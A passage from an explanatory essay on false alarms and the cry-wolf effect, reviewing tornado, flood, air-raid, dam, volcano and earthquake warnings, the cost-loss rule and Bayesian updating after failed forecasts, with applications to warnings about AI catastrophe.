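| Study | False alarms measured by | Outcome | Where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Tornado deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Kotani and colleagues | Official ratio | Flood deaths, injuries and losses | More harm |
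| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Reported protective action | Less action |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Reported protective action | No clear difference |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's impressions | Reported protective action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | People's impressions | Reported protective action | More action |
| Watanabe and colleagues | People's impressions | Evacuation | Less evacuation |
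| Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi | People's impressions | Reported protective action | No clear difference |

The results based on impressions conflict, perhaps because people's behaviour also shapes their impressions. Someone who goes down to the cellar at every warning will remember coming back up several times to find the house untouched, while someone who ignores warnings may barely notice that they were false. This would make people who take shelter report more false alarms, as they did in the south-eastern United States. The opposite pattern could arise if people who stayed at home during a flood warning justify it afterwards by saying that the warnings are usually wrong. A survey that asks about impressions and behaviour at the same time cannot show which came first.

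Results based on official false-alarm ratios are more consistent, with three of the four pointing to a cry-wolf effect. But it is odd that a ratio should influence people who don't know it. Trainor and colleagues suggest that experience of false alarms may change what people do even if they cannot report the rate accurately. This is plausible, since players in laboratory games also responded to errors that they had little chance to count. Alternatively, the ratio may partly reflect which places are dangerous for other reasons. These studies cannot rule that out, because nobody has assigned false alarms to real communities at random.

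Surveys may also miss the harm because they ask whether people acted, not how quickly. Lim and colleagues cite research by Paul and others on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which found that people in an area with frequent false alarms did not respond to warnings in time. If false alarms make people stop to check whether a warning is real, most may still reach shelter and truthfully tell an interviewer that they did, but a few will get there too late. False alarms could therefore raise the death toll without reducing the number of people who say they took cover.

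Respondents may not recognise a cry-wolf effect in themselves. When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted on a tornado alert, 459 said they had not believed it was accurate, while 868 said a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger. Some of those experiences were presumably false alarms, but others may have been tornadoes that passed by safely. The most common answer, from 1,341 people, was that they had not thought the storm was a threat.

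### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia's invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop a smartphone app that told people when an air alert began and ended in their area. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) compared people's movement just before and just after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. It used location data from 17 million mobile devices, which covered about 60% of the country's connected population. People could not predict the minute at which an alert would come, so a sudden change in movement straight afterwards was almost certainly a response to it.

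In the first months people moved quickly when an alert sounded, but by late summer they responded much less. Altitude data show that devices moved downwards after alerts early in the war but hardly did later, which suggests that people had not switched to underground shelter closer to hand, a change that might have made the weaker response harmless. Ukrainians also knew the "rule of two walls", which means sheltering indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the outside. More people following this rule at home would not seem to explain the decline, because the response fell just as much among devices that were at least 100 metres from home or already on the move.

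Van Dijcke and colleagues then tried to separate fatigue from a loss of trust. If false alarms had caused the decline, people should have kept responding where attacks usually followed the alerts. The researchers grouped the alerts by how many in the same area had been false over the previous three, seven and fourteen days. The response declined by about the same amount whether false alarms had been common or rare, but somewhat more where people had spent longer under alerts in the previous three weeks. The researchers concluded that people were suffering from alert fatigue.

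This evidence counts against a cry-wolf effect but doesn't rule it out. The comparison went back only two weeks, and trust might decline over months. Each alert also covered a whole region, so even when an attack followed, most people who had taken shelter would have seen no sign of it and could reasonably have felt that the alert was false for them.

The case for fatigue is weaker still if the word means exhaustion, because people could still respond strongly when they thought the danger was greater. When the government added a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, as it did around Ukraine's Independence Day, the response to local alerts rose by about 50%. People 275 kilometres farther from the front line responded about half as much, although the researchers did not expect the chance of a bombing to vary much within an alert region. Both findings would make sense if people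 had become used to the danger, or had learned that any single alert was unlikely to end in a strike on their own street. The researchers count this normalisation as fatigue, but people who have come to feel safe need a reason to think that a particular alert matters, instead of the break from alerts, or reduction in their number, that exhausted people need.

The alerts remained valuable even as people responded to them less. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's movements after alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35–45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at the beginning, they could have avoided a further 8–15% of the casualties later in the period.

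### Eight false sirens in Carnation

The most obvious loss of trust comes from Carnation, Washington, where every emergency siren was a false alarm. The town has about 2,000 residents and lies downstream of a 200-foot dam owned by the city of Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the sirens and a recorded message telling everyone to evacuate because the dam had failed. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (Nautilus, 2024) describes the panic that followed. Residents believed they had an hour at most, and traffic out of town came to a standstill. One woman turned back and waited in her driveway to die.

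By March 2024 there had been seven more false alarms. The woman who had waited in her driveway told Nautilus that she no longer trusted the siren and would wait next time to find out whether the alarm was real. The mayor said he drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and that nobody joined him there. That doesn't prove everyone stayed home, since people certainly tried to leave the first time, but there is little doubt that trust suffered. After the sixth false alarm, the town declared a state of emergency to press Seattle for repairs.

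Carnation differs from a tornado-prone county in two ways that would make a cry-wolf effect stronger. The alarms came from faulty equipment and human error, so residents could not tell themselves that the warning had been sensible and the danger had merely missed them. The dam has also never failed, so no alarm has ever been followed by the disaster it warned of. About a quarter of American tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, which regularly reminds people why they should listen. Warnings of an AI catastrophe share this second problem, because no earlier catastrophe has shown that they should be taken seriously.

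The false alarms did some good even in Carnation, where the director of the senior centre said her staff now understood the evacuation procedures better and were more prepared. Reactions were similarly mixed in Hawaii in January 2018, when officials mistakenly sent a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a survey afterwards, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time.

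Many Hawaiians spent those 38 minutes asking neighbours, searching online or listening for air-raid sirens that never sounded. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher who worked on the survey, told Nautilus that people often check what others are doing before they act. A false alarm could therefore delay even people who still trust later warnings, if they wait for neighbours who do not.

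## When a failed warning was a mistake, and how much trust it should cost

Carnation's false sirens were mistakes because nobody had reason to think the dam was failing. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a flood and the river stays low, the warning was also a false alarm, but it may not have been a mistake. Whether it was right to warn depends on what the forecaster knew at the time, how burdensome the precautions were and how much harm a flood would have done.

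### When a warning is worth giving

Meteorologists use a simple test called the cost-loss rule. Suppose a precaution costs C and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss L. People who take the precaution pay C whatever happens. People who do nothing lose L with probability p, which costs them pL on average. The precaution is worth taking, and the warning worth giving, when pL is greater than C, or:

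p > C / L

The 20% threshold in the salting game came from this rule. If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1%, and a forecaster who warns at that probability will be wrong 99 times in 100. Heeding a hundred such warnings costs 100 and prevents one loss of 100, so people break even. At 2%, 98 of the hundred warnings are still false, but people who heed them all spend 100 to prevent losses of 200.

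Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the losses in the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering the boy costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false. The villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

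A forecaster can get the probability wrong, or get it right and still warn at the wrong threshold. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong, which a single false alarm can't show. But by Roulston and Smith's figures, 5% is below the threshold for a warning, so the boy should not have called the villagers even if his estimate was accurate. He was right to warn them only if a wolf would have killed more than six sheep.

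The same reasoning explains why bodies overreact. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of a noise that may be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Panic, coughing, vomiting and fever also do little harm compared with what they sometimes prevent, so a healthy body will often produce them when they aren't needed. That is why doctors can usually suppress them safely, but suppressing a patient's cough after surgery may lead to pneumonia.

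Nesse's conclusion that 99% of flights from lions will be false alarms holds only for noises right at the threshold, where the chance of a lion is 1%. If every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, an animal that ran at anything above 1% would be wrong only about half the time. A very high false alarm ratio can be compatible with good judgement, but it is not evidence of it. Anyone whose warnings always fail can claim to be using a low threshold, and checking that claim would take hundreds of 1% warnings.

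The threshold for taking a risk seriously falls as the possible loss grows. The philosopher Huw Price argues this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written after the journal *Nature* urged people that year to stop talking about an AI doomsday. For AI that could wipe out humanity, he suggests that the highest risk we might accept is roughly that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million.

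One objection is that anybody could then demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that we need experts to judge such claims, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply depends on the experts' credibility. It also leaves out C, which would be much larger for halting AI development than for keeping a patient in hospital overnight.

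### What lost trust adds to the price

An animal that runs from the wind loses some calories, but its legs will still work next time. A public forecaster may find that people no longer listen. Suppose each false alarm costs K in lost credibility, on top of the precaution. A warning then costs C for certain and K with probability 1 − p, so it is worth giving when pL is greater than C + (1 − p)K. Rearranged, that is:

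p > (C + K) / (L + K)

If C is 1 and L is 100, a K of 10 raises the threshold from 1% to 10%. The effect is large because K is ten times the cost of the precaution, though only a tenth of the loss.

A K of 10 means roughly that each false alarm adds ten percentage points to the chance that people ignore a later warning that would have saved them. That is probably too high for an ordinary false alarm. In the British game about seasonal forecasts, about three extra false alarms reduced what players would pay for protection by 8%, or a little under 3% each. If people's response to real disasters fell by that much, K would be about 3 and the threshold about 4%. Misses can also reduce trust, as they did in the American tornado surveys, which lowers the threshold. If a miss also does 10 units of damage to credibility, the 10% threshold falls to about 9%.

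K also limits Price's argument. If a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to a later disaster of the same size, then K grows along with L. If K is always a tenth of L, the threshold never falls below about 9%, however terrible the disaster. But this applies only to public alarms. A government can take a small risk seriously by funding research, without raising an alarm that could turn out to be false. And if there will be no later chance to warn, losing credibility does no harm, so K is zero.

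Roulston and Smith tie trust to the forecaster's warning threshold rather than to each false alarm. They assume that the lower the threshold, the fewer warnings people obey. In their simplest case, every forecast probability is equally common, precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss, and the share of people who obey equals the threshold. A forecaster who warns at 1% or higher covers nearly every disaster, but only one person in a hundred obeys, so the warnings prevent about 1% of the losses. The best threshold is 58%, where warnings cover two-thirds of the losses and 58% of people obey, which prevents about 38% of the losses.

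That example assumes a very suspicious public. In a milder case, with C at 1% of L, about 40% of people would obey even a forecaster who warned whenever the probability reached 1%. The best threshold in this case is about 30%, at which 79% obey and total costs are less than half what they are at the 1% threshold.

Britain's Met Office used a 60% threshold for early warnings of severe weather. According to Roulston and Smith, that would suit people who are very intolerant of false alarms. But if the danger is also rare, choosing the best threshold for such people reduces costs by less than 5%, because they respond only to near certainty, which forecasters can rarely offer. They add that nobody knows much about how false alarms affect compliance. They recommend publishing probabilities, so that forecasters don't have to guess how many false alarms their audience will tolerate.

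Distrust can also make a warning less useful now. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority that pays for police and fire crews whenever it orders an evacuation, however few people leave. Suppose the order costs 0.5, and everyone leaving would cost another 0.5 and prevent a loss of 100 if disaster struck. If everyone obeys, the authority should order an evacuation once the probability of disaster reaches 1%. If only one person in ten obeys, it should wait until the probability reaches 5.5%. A distrusted authority therefore has a reason to keep quiet about dangers that a trusted one would announce, so a history of false alarms could eventually lead it to give no warning of a real disaster.

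### Forty false alarms on Mount Ontake

In 2014 Mount Ontake in Japan erupted and killed 63 people. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, 2026) ran a machine-learning forecast on old seismic records from Ontake and four other volcanoes to see whether acting on it would have been worthwhile. They put the cost of closing Ontake's trails at $1 million a day and the loss from a missed eruption at $400 million. The forecast would have caught the eruption but raised 40 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of about 98%. Acting on it would still have cut losses by about 90%, because 40 closures at $1 million each come to a tenth of the loss from a missed eruption.

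This assumes that people would obey the forty-first alarm as readily as the first. Suppose instead that all the false alarms came before the eruption and that each made people 2% less likely to obey the next one. The chance that they would obey when the eruption came would be 45%, and the saving would fall from 90% to about 35%. If each false alarm reduced obedience by 6%, the forecast would cost more than it saved. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out trust and suggest adding it in future work.

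Researchers forecasting eruptions at Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, would rather reduce the number of separate alarms than make the forecast less sensitive. They kept each warning in force until the forecast had stayed below its threshold for five days, which merged many brief alarms into a few longer ones. Under this rule, warnings covered 7.2% of days between 2015 and 2020, including the days before the fatal eruption.

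The recommended starting threshold across the five volcanoes is about 0.65 to 0.70. This is not comparable to Roulston and Smith's 58%, because it is a score from a computer model, and a score of 0.65 does not mean a 65% chance of an eruption.

### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

In August 1976 the authorities on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated about 73,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year, and explosions had begun on 8 July. Many scientists feared a sudden, violent eruption like the one at Mont Pelée on Martinique in 1902. Over nine months, 26 explosions threw out only old rock and ash, and no fresh magma reached the surface. Nobody died. The evacuation lasted up to six months and cost about $342 million. (Ardid and colleagues mention this evacuation but place it on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name.)

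*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) estimated how dangerous the volcano should have looked at the time. Seven volcanologists judged how likely each warning sign would be if magma was rising and if it was not. The researchers combined these judgements with the observations from 1976. For the end of August, they found about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months and a 50% chance of no eruption. The volcanologists could not completely forget what their field had learned since 1976, so these figures may differ slightly from what a careful expert would have said then.

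On 10 August, one scientist estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. The evacuation is still easy to defend, even though seven in eight evacuations at that probability would be false alarms. If a large eruption would have killed one in ten of the people in the area, the evacuation was worth its cost as long as a life was valued at more than about $370,000.

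Officials and scientists also made mistakes. On 16 August the prefect, the island's chief government official, put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have been a sign that magma was near the surface, but the glass had come from an eruption in 1530. The evacuation may also have gone on too long. By mid-October little evidence for magma remained. Officials had reopened some areas, but they did not formally end the evacuation until 15 December.

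According to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015), the crisis left people distrustful of science, and some still believe that officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons. A few experts had argued in public as if each of them knew the truth. Because so much else went wrong, it is hard to say how much the false alarm itself reduced trust. A calm public statement that there was a one-in-eight chance of disaster might have reduced it much less.

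### How far a quiet date should lower trust

The scientist who said 12.5% and the prefect who said 99.99% both warned of something that did not happen, but they should not lose the same amount of trust. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out the difference. Suppose a warner gave an event probability q of happening by some date, and a sceptic gave it probability r. If the date passes quietly, the warner had given that outcome a probability of 1 − q and the sceptic had given it 1 − r. The odds on the warner's view should then be multiplied by:

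(1 − q) / (1 − r)

Suppose someone thinks a warner and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, the sceptic gave the event a 1% chance, and it doesn't happen. If the warner gave it 20%, this multiplies the odds in the warner's favour by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, and confidence in the warner falls from 50% to 45%. If the warner gave it 90%, confidence falls to 9%. By the same calculation, confidence in the scientist in Guadeloupe would fall to 47%, and confidence in the prefect to about 0.01%.

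| Forecasts that failed | Starting from 10% confidence | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One at 20%** | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| **Three in a row at 20%** | 6% | 35% | 83% |
| **One at 50%** | 5% | 34% | 82% |
| **One at 90%** | 1% | 9% | 48% |

Three failed 20% forecasts damage a forecaster's credibility about as much as one failed 50% forecast. Being right raises credibility by much more. If the event happens after a 20% forecast, that multiplies the odds that the forecaster is credible by 20, so someone who began at 50% should end at 95%.

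The same calculation applies to the *AI 2027* team's estimate of a 35–65% chance of AI better than top human experts before 2028. If 2027 ends without such AI, someone who began equally confident in the team and in a sceptic who put the chance at 1% should lower their confidence in the team's view from 50% to between 40% (for the 35% estimate) and 26% (for the 65% estimate). The fall would be smaller if the sceptic had given a higher chance, because the sceptic would also have been somewhat surprised.

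All these figures assume that the two people stated their real beliefs, that everyone agrees whether the event happened, and that the warning did not prevent it. They also assume that the audience has learned nothing else in the meantime. In practice, people will have watched AI progress throughout 2027, and what they saw could matter more than the date passing.

The figure for three forecasts in a row also depends on how they are related. It applies when each 20% is the chance for the next period after the previous one has passed quietly, which makes the chance of three quiet periods 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the warner had instead given a 60% chance at the outset, split evenly over three years, the chance of three quiet years would be 40%, and confidence would fall from 50% to 29%. If the three forecasts concerned different events with a single cause, so that either all of them would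 happen or none would, three failures would be no more informative than one, and confidence would fall only to 45%. Ten people who forecast AGI from the same trend are close to this last case, so counting their failures as ten separate ones would be a mistake.

A predicted date that passes without incident is much stronger evidence about timing than about danger. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AGI will come soon and be dangerous, 30% that it will come later and be dangerous, and 30% that it will come later and be harmless. People who expect AGI soon gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by a certain date, and everyone else gave 1%. If the date passes without AGI, the chance that it will come soon and be dangerous falls from 40% to 6%. But the chance that it will be dangerous at all falls only from 70% to 53%, because half of the lost probability moves to the view that it will come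 later and be dangerous. If the failed forecast had been 20% instead of 90%, the chance of danger would have fallen by less than three points.

Audiences may not revise their beliefs this way, but if they did, K would be small for exactly the warnings that the cost-loss rule allows at low probabilities. If a boy repeatedly warned of a 5% chance of a wolf and a sceptic put the chance at 0.5%, it would take 15 warnings with no wolf to halve the odds on the boy's view relative to the sceptic's. K becomes large when a forecaster claims too much certainty or when the audience ignores the stated probability.

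### Predictions of the end of the world

Predictions of human extinction are a special case, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point in reply to Ryan Briggs, who had compared warnings about AI with religious prophecies and pointed out that predictions of the world's end had always failed. The post concludes that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

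The argument draws on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which held that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. In one of its examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Only one in eleven of the histories in which people are still alive after one period includes an eruption. Survivors who trusted their own records would therefore put the risk at about 9% rather than 50%.

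Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out a piece of evidence. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, probably no one would have survived, so the fact that people are alive is a reason to think the risk is low. For example, suppose people have survived eleven periods, one of which had an eruption. A one-in-eleven chance of an eruption in each period makes that record about 72 times as likely as a one-in-two chance does. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption doesn't affect this ratio because it applies in both cases.

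Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth all along. She could have seen humanity die out if it had, so no selection effect distorts her view. She would conclude from the record that the risk is low. People on Earth have the same record, and Thomas sees no reason why they should conclude otherwise.

A commenter on the forum post made a similar point with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it hundreds of times, and if it ever lands heads, a blue tile may be painted red. People whose tile is still blue will have seen fewer heads than average, but the best estimate of the coin's bias still comes from counting the heads. The post's author replied that a person can see either colour of tile but cannot observe their own extinction. That is true, but it doesn't explain why survival should be weaker evidence than a blue tile.

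Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised the same worry in 2005, arguing that the Earth's long survival could not rule out even very frequent cosmic catastrophes, since observers will always find that their own planet survived. Thomas replies that our survival is still something we learned about the world, even if we could not have learned the opposite. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humanity's survival for about 200,000 years favours an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over one of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. They worried that the selection effect made such estimates misleading, but Thomas argues that the figure needs no correction.

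His argument depends on the disputed assumption that ordinary reasoning about chances should not change because some outcomes leave fewer people alive to do the reasoning. He expects some philosophers to disagree. But rejecting the assumption has strange consequences, since people who survived any number of catastrophes that had been predicted with near certainty would have no reason to doubt whoever predicted them.

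If Thomas is right, the updating rule applies to extinction as it does to anything else. An audience that is equally confident in a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of extinction and a sceptic who gives 1% should lower its confidence in the forecaster from 50% to about 11% after ten such predictions fail. But the failures count mainly against the people who made the predictions and the methods they used. A prophet's misreading of scripture is little evidence against an engineer's argument that AI will be hard to control, unless the engineer relies on a similar method. Briggs thinks AI warnings do closely follow the pattern of messianic prophecy. This might make us suspicious of why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't test the engineer's argument.

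The selection argument is weaker still for disasters that would leave survivors. *we live in the luckiest timeline*, a LessWrong post, applies it to the Cold War on the grounds that we would not exist in a world destroyed by nuclear war. A commenter objected that even an all-out war would have killed only perhaps a quarter of humanity. Most people would have lived to remember it, so its absence from history is ordinary evidence that we avoided it.

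People who warn of extinction have a disadvantage that weather forecasters don't. A forecaster loses a little trust after each false alarm but can regain it when a storm arrives. Someone who predicts extinction can also lose trust each time a date passes, but can't regain it if the prediction comes true, because no one will survive. They can earn trust only from events short of extinction, such as a smaller disaster of the same kind or a correct forecast of the steps that would lead to extinction.

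## What happened after earlier predictions of disaster passed their dates

Most weather warnings expire within hours or days, and people who live with them hear dozens in a lifetime. A public prediction that names a date for a disaster months or years ahead is a single claim, which everyone can check on the same day. Earthquake predictions are the closest comparison, because several people have predicted earthquakes for specific dates and social scientists sometimes questioned the public about them.

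### Iben Browning's earthquake

In the late 1980s Iben Browning, a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology, began telling business audiences that a damaging earthquake could strike near Memphis in early December 1990. The area lies in the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced three very large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. Browning thought that an unusually strong pull from the Moon and Sun would set off faults already under strain, and he gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 within a couple of days of 3 December.

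In *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid area in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. The tidal pull on 3 December 1990, Browning's predicted date, was less than 1% stronger than at a peak in 1982 and slightly weaker than at a peak in 1964, and no significant earthquake followed either peak.

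Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction. The exception was David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University and had recently run the organisation that coordinates earthquake planning among the central states. In June 1990 he wrote a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record, and newspapers across the region repeated his endorsement. Browning claimed, for example, to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989 in a talk, but a recording showed he had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes around the world at about that time, and perhaps a volcano or two. This was a safe prediction, since about 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 happen every year.

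Emergency managers asked for an official scientific evaluation in May, but the evaluation, which thoroughly refuted the prediction, did not appear until 18 October. Three days later, two newspapers revealed that in the 1970s Stewart had promoted a psychic's prediction of an earthquake in North Carolina. By then a magnitude 4.7 earthquake had shaken the region, and many people were too frightened to be reassured. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, and school closures kept up to 40,000 of the state's students at home on the predicted date. About 30 broadcasting vans went to New Madrid, a town of 3,300 people. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

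Applications for earthquake insurance at one Missouri insurer fell from about 2,000 a day before the date of Browning's predicted earthquake to about 50 a day afterwards. The drop could reflect a loss of trust, but it would also have happened if everyone who wanted insurance had already bought it. Spence and colleagues feared "a backlash of apathy" about earthquakes but did not measure one. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* instead credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

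The two accounts are compatible, because people can keep the torch and the bottled water and still decide that Browning was a crank. John Farley's book, as the bookseller Powell's describes it, uses four surveys from before and after the predicted date to show how much awareness and preparation persisted. Neither awareness nor preparation measures trust in whoever gave the warning.

*Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* (Major and Atwood, 1997) came closer to measuring trust. Major and Atwood asked people how believable they found news reports about an earthquake prediction, and compared the answers over time. After the prediction failed, some people found the reports more believable, some found them less believable, and others did not change their minds. The average could therefore stay level because the increases and decreases cancelled out. Major and Atwood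 explain the split with a theory that people under threat protect themselves with comforting illusions. A simpler explanation may account for part of it. News reports include critics' views as well as those of the person making the prediction, and the critics turn out to be right when no earthquake happens.

Browning's failure should have increased trust in seismologists, most of whom had told people to ignore him. It could have damaged that trust only if the public confused him with them, and seismologists had made that confusion easy. Many stayed silent because they did not want to dignify the prediction. Others said that nobody can predict earthquakes but that one could strike at any time, which listeners could take to mean that Browning might be right. Memphis State University was the only institution that systematically enclosed a rebuttal with its leaflets on earthquake preparation.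 Spence and colleagues had the impression, which they admit was subjective, that people around Memphis were calmer.

The quiet week was much worse for Browning's theory than his famous 50% forecast suggests. That failure alone should not have discredited him under the updating rule in the previous section. But he had also given roughly even odds of large earthquakes in Tokyo and California, which he combined into an 87% chance of at least one of the three, and he was almost certain of a major earthquake somewhere in a band of latitudes around the world.

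Mainstream scientists have also made dated predictions that failed. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) describes a prediction from within the profession that a large earthquake would strike Peru in 1981. One of the two scientists behind it, William Spence, later led the official study of Browning. In 1995 Charles Sammis, the chairman of geology at the University of Southern California, expected an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 to 6.5 in central California by 9 July. When it did not come, he told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that "the prediction was a failure", but also that seismic activity was still rising and there was every reason to expect a moderate earthquake. Both statements could be true, but a listener who knew only about the missed date would have had to take the second on trust.

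### Los Angeles after three alarms

The best evidence on how a failed date affects trust comes from Los Angeles. In February 1976, scientists announced that a large area of land along the San Andreas fault had risen, a possible sign of a coming great earthquake. In April, the seismologist James Whitcomb said that an earthquake could strike within a year, but he withdrew the statement in December. Henry Minturn, who claimed to be a geophysicist, predicted an earthquake for 20 December 1976. The earthquake did not happen, and his scientific credentials turned out to be false.

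For *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California* (1980), Turner, Nigg and colleagues questioned residents repeatedly from February 1977 to the end of 1978, and again after a small earthquake on New Year's Day 1979. In the first survey, 43% said a damaging earthquake would definitely or probably strike southern California within twelve months. No significant earthquake struck Los Angeles in those twelve months or in the rest of 1978.

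Expectations of an earthquake fell mainly in the first six months, before anyone's twelve months were up, then stayed roughly level as the deadline passed. A cry-wolf effect should have appeared later, as more people realised they had been wrong. Suspicion that scientists and officials were withholding information did not change over the period. Confidence in scientists' existing ability to predict earthquakes rose, although scientists had done nothing to justify the increase.

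At the end of 1978, the researchers also asked people whether they remembered a prediction that had failed or been withdrawn. The table compares the same people's answers from February 1977 and the end of 1978.

| | Remembered a failed or withdrawn prediction | Did not remember one |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected a damaging earthquake within a year** | 47% → 38% | 35% → 35% |
| **Thought scientists could already predict earthquakes with some accuracy** | 46% → 57% | 45% → 60% |
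| **Were well prepared** | 55% → 76% | 51% → 67% |

People who remembered a failure became less likely to expect an earthquake soon, and their confidence in prediction rose less than other people's. They also increased their preparations more. The first two differences fit a mild cry-wolf effect, but the third is the opposite of what it would produce. Turner and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because some of their comparisons over different periods supported a false-alarm effect and others contradicted it. They did not test these differences for statistical significance.

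They found the idea that a threat seems credible while people are talking about it more promising. Among those who thought news coverage of earthquakes had declined, the share who said they had recently become more concerned fell from 34% to 14%, compared with a fall from 29% to 20% among everyone else. On this account, people lose interest because the subject has left the news, whether or not anyone has been proved wrong. A lost audience may then be easier to win back, since people who have merely stopped hearing about a danger have no grudge against whoever warned them.

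The small earthquake on New Year's Day, which nobody had predicted, reduced confidence in earthquake prediction more than the failed predictions did. Afterwards, fewer people believed that scientists would eventually learn to predict earthquakes accurately, much as misses reduced trust in the laboratory and tornado studies. But people were also less inclined to suspect that scientists had been hiding something.

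Turner and colleagues point out that the boy in the fable knows there is no wolf. The villagers stop listening to him because he lied, so we can learn little from the fable about how they would have treated a boy who honestly mistook a dog for a wolf. The researchers tested whether people who already suspected scientists and officials of withholding information lost more belief in the danger than others did, and found no sign that they did. But there had been no clear loss of trust for this suspicion to explain.

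The first of these surveys took place about two months after Minturn's date and a year after the first announcement, so it may have missed immediate reactions to his failure. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test the effect of a single dramatic false alarm. Still, Minturn's exposure cannot have made people in Los Angeles very wary of amateur forecasters, because nineteen months later half of those questioned said they would take seriously an earthquake prediction from a self-educated amateur.

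People also changed Whitcomb's statement as they passed it on. He had said that an earthquake might come at any time in the following year, but many people understood him to mean April 1977, the end of that period. A forecaster who gives a range of dates may therefore be blamed when nothing happens on one particular date.

### Parkfield's earthquake, nearly twelve years late

Few scientists supported Browning's and Minturn's predictions, but the US government backed the Parkfield forecast. Parkfield is a tiny settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Moderate earthquakes had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about once every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted with 95% confidence that the next would strike before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield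 Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the national body responsible for evaluating them had approved.

The predicted Parkfield earthquake had not happened by January 1993. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) argued that the forecasters had been too generous to themselves. They had used a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the earthquake will come too early and a 2.5% chance that it will come too late. By 1985 everyone knew that it had not come early, so the forecasters should have used a one-sided interval, which would have ended in October 1991. They had also left out the 1934 earthquake, which came about ten years too early for the pattern. By their own method, the chance of no earthquake before 1993 was closer to one in forty than one in twenty, so a faulty method is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

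The earthquake came in September 2004, nearly twelve years later than Bakun and Lindh had predicted. It was about magnitude 6, as they had expected, and occurred on the stretch of fault they had named.

While people were still waiting, it was hard to know what the delay meant. *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, in a LibreTexts geology textbook, compares the Parkfield scientists to a man whose bus is due at noon. At twenty past, he may think the bus must be about to arrive, or he may begin to doubt that it is coming at all. Each further minute without a bus makes him more expectant if he trusts the timetable and more doubtful if he doesn't.

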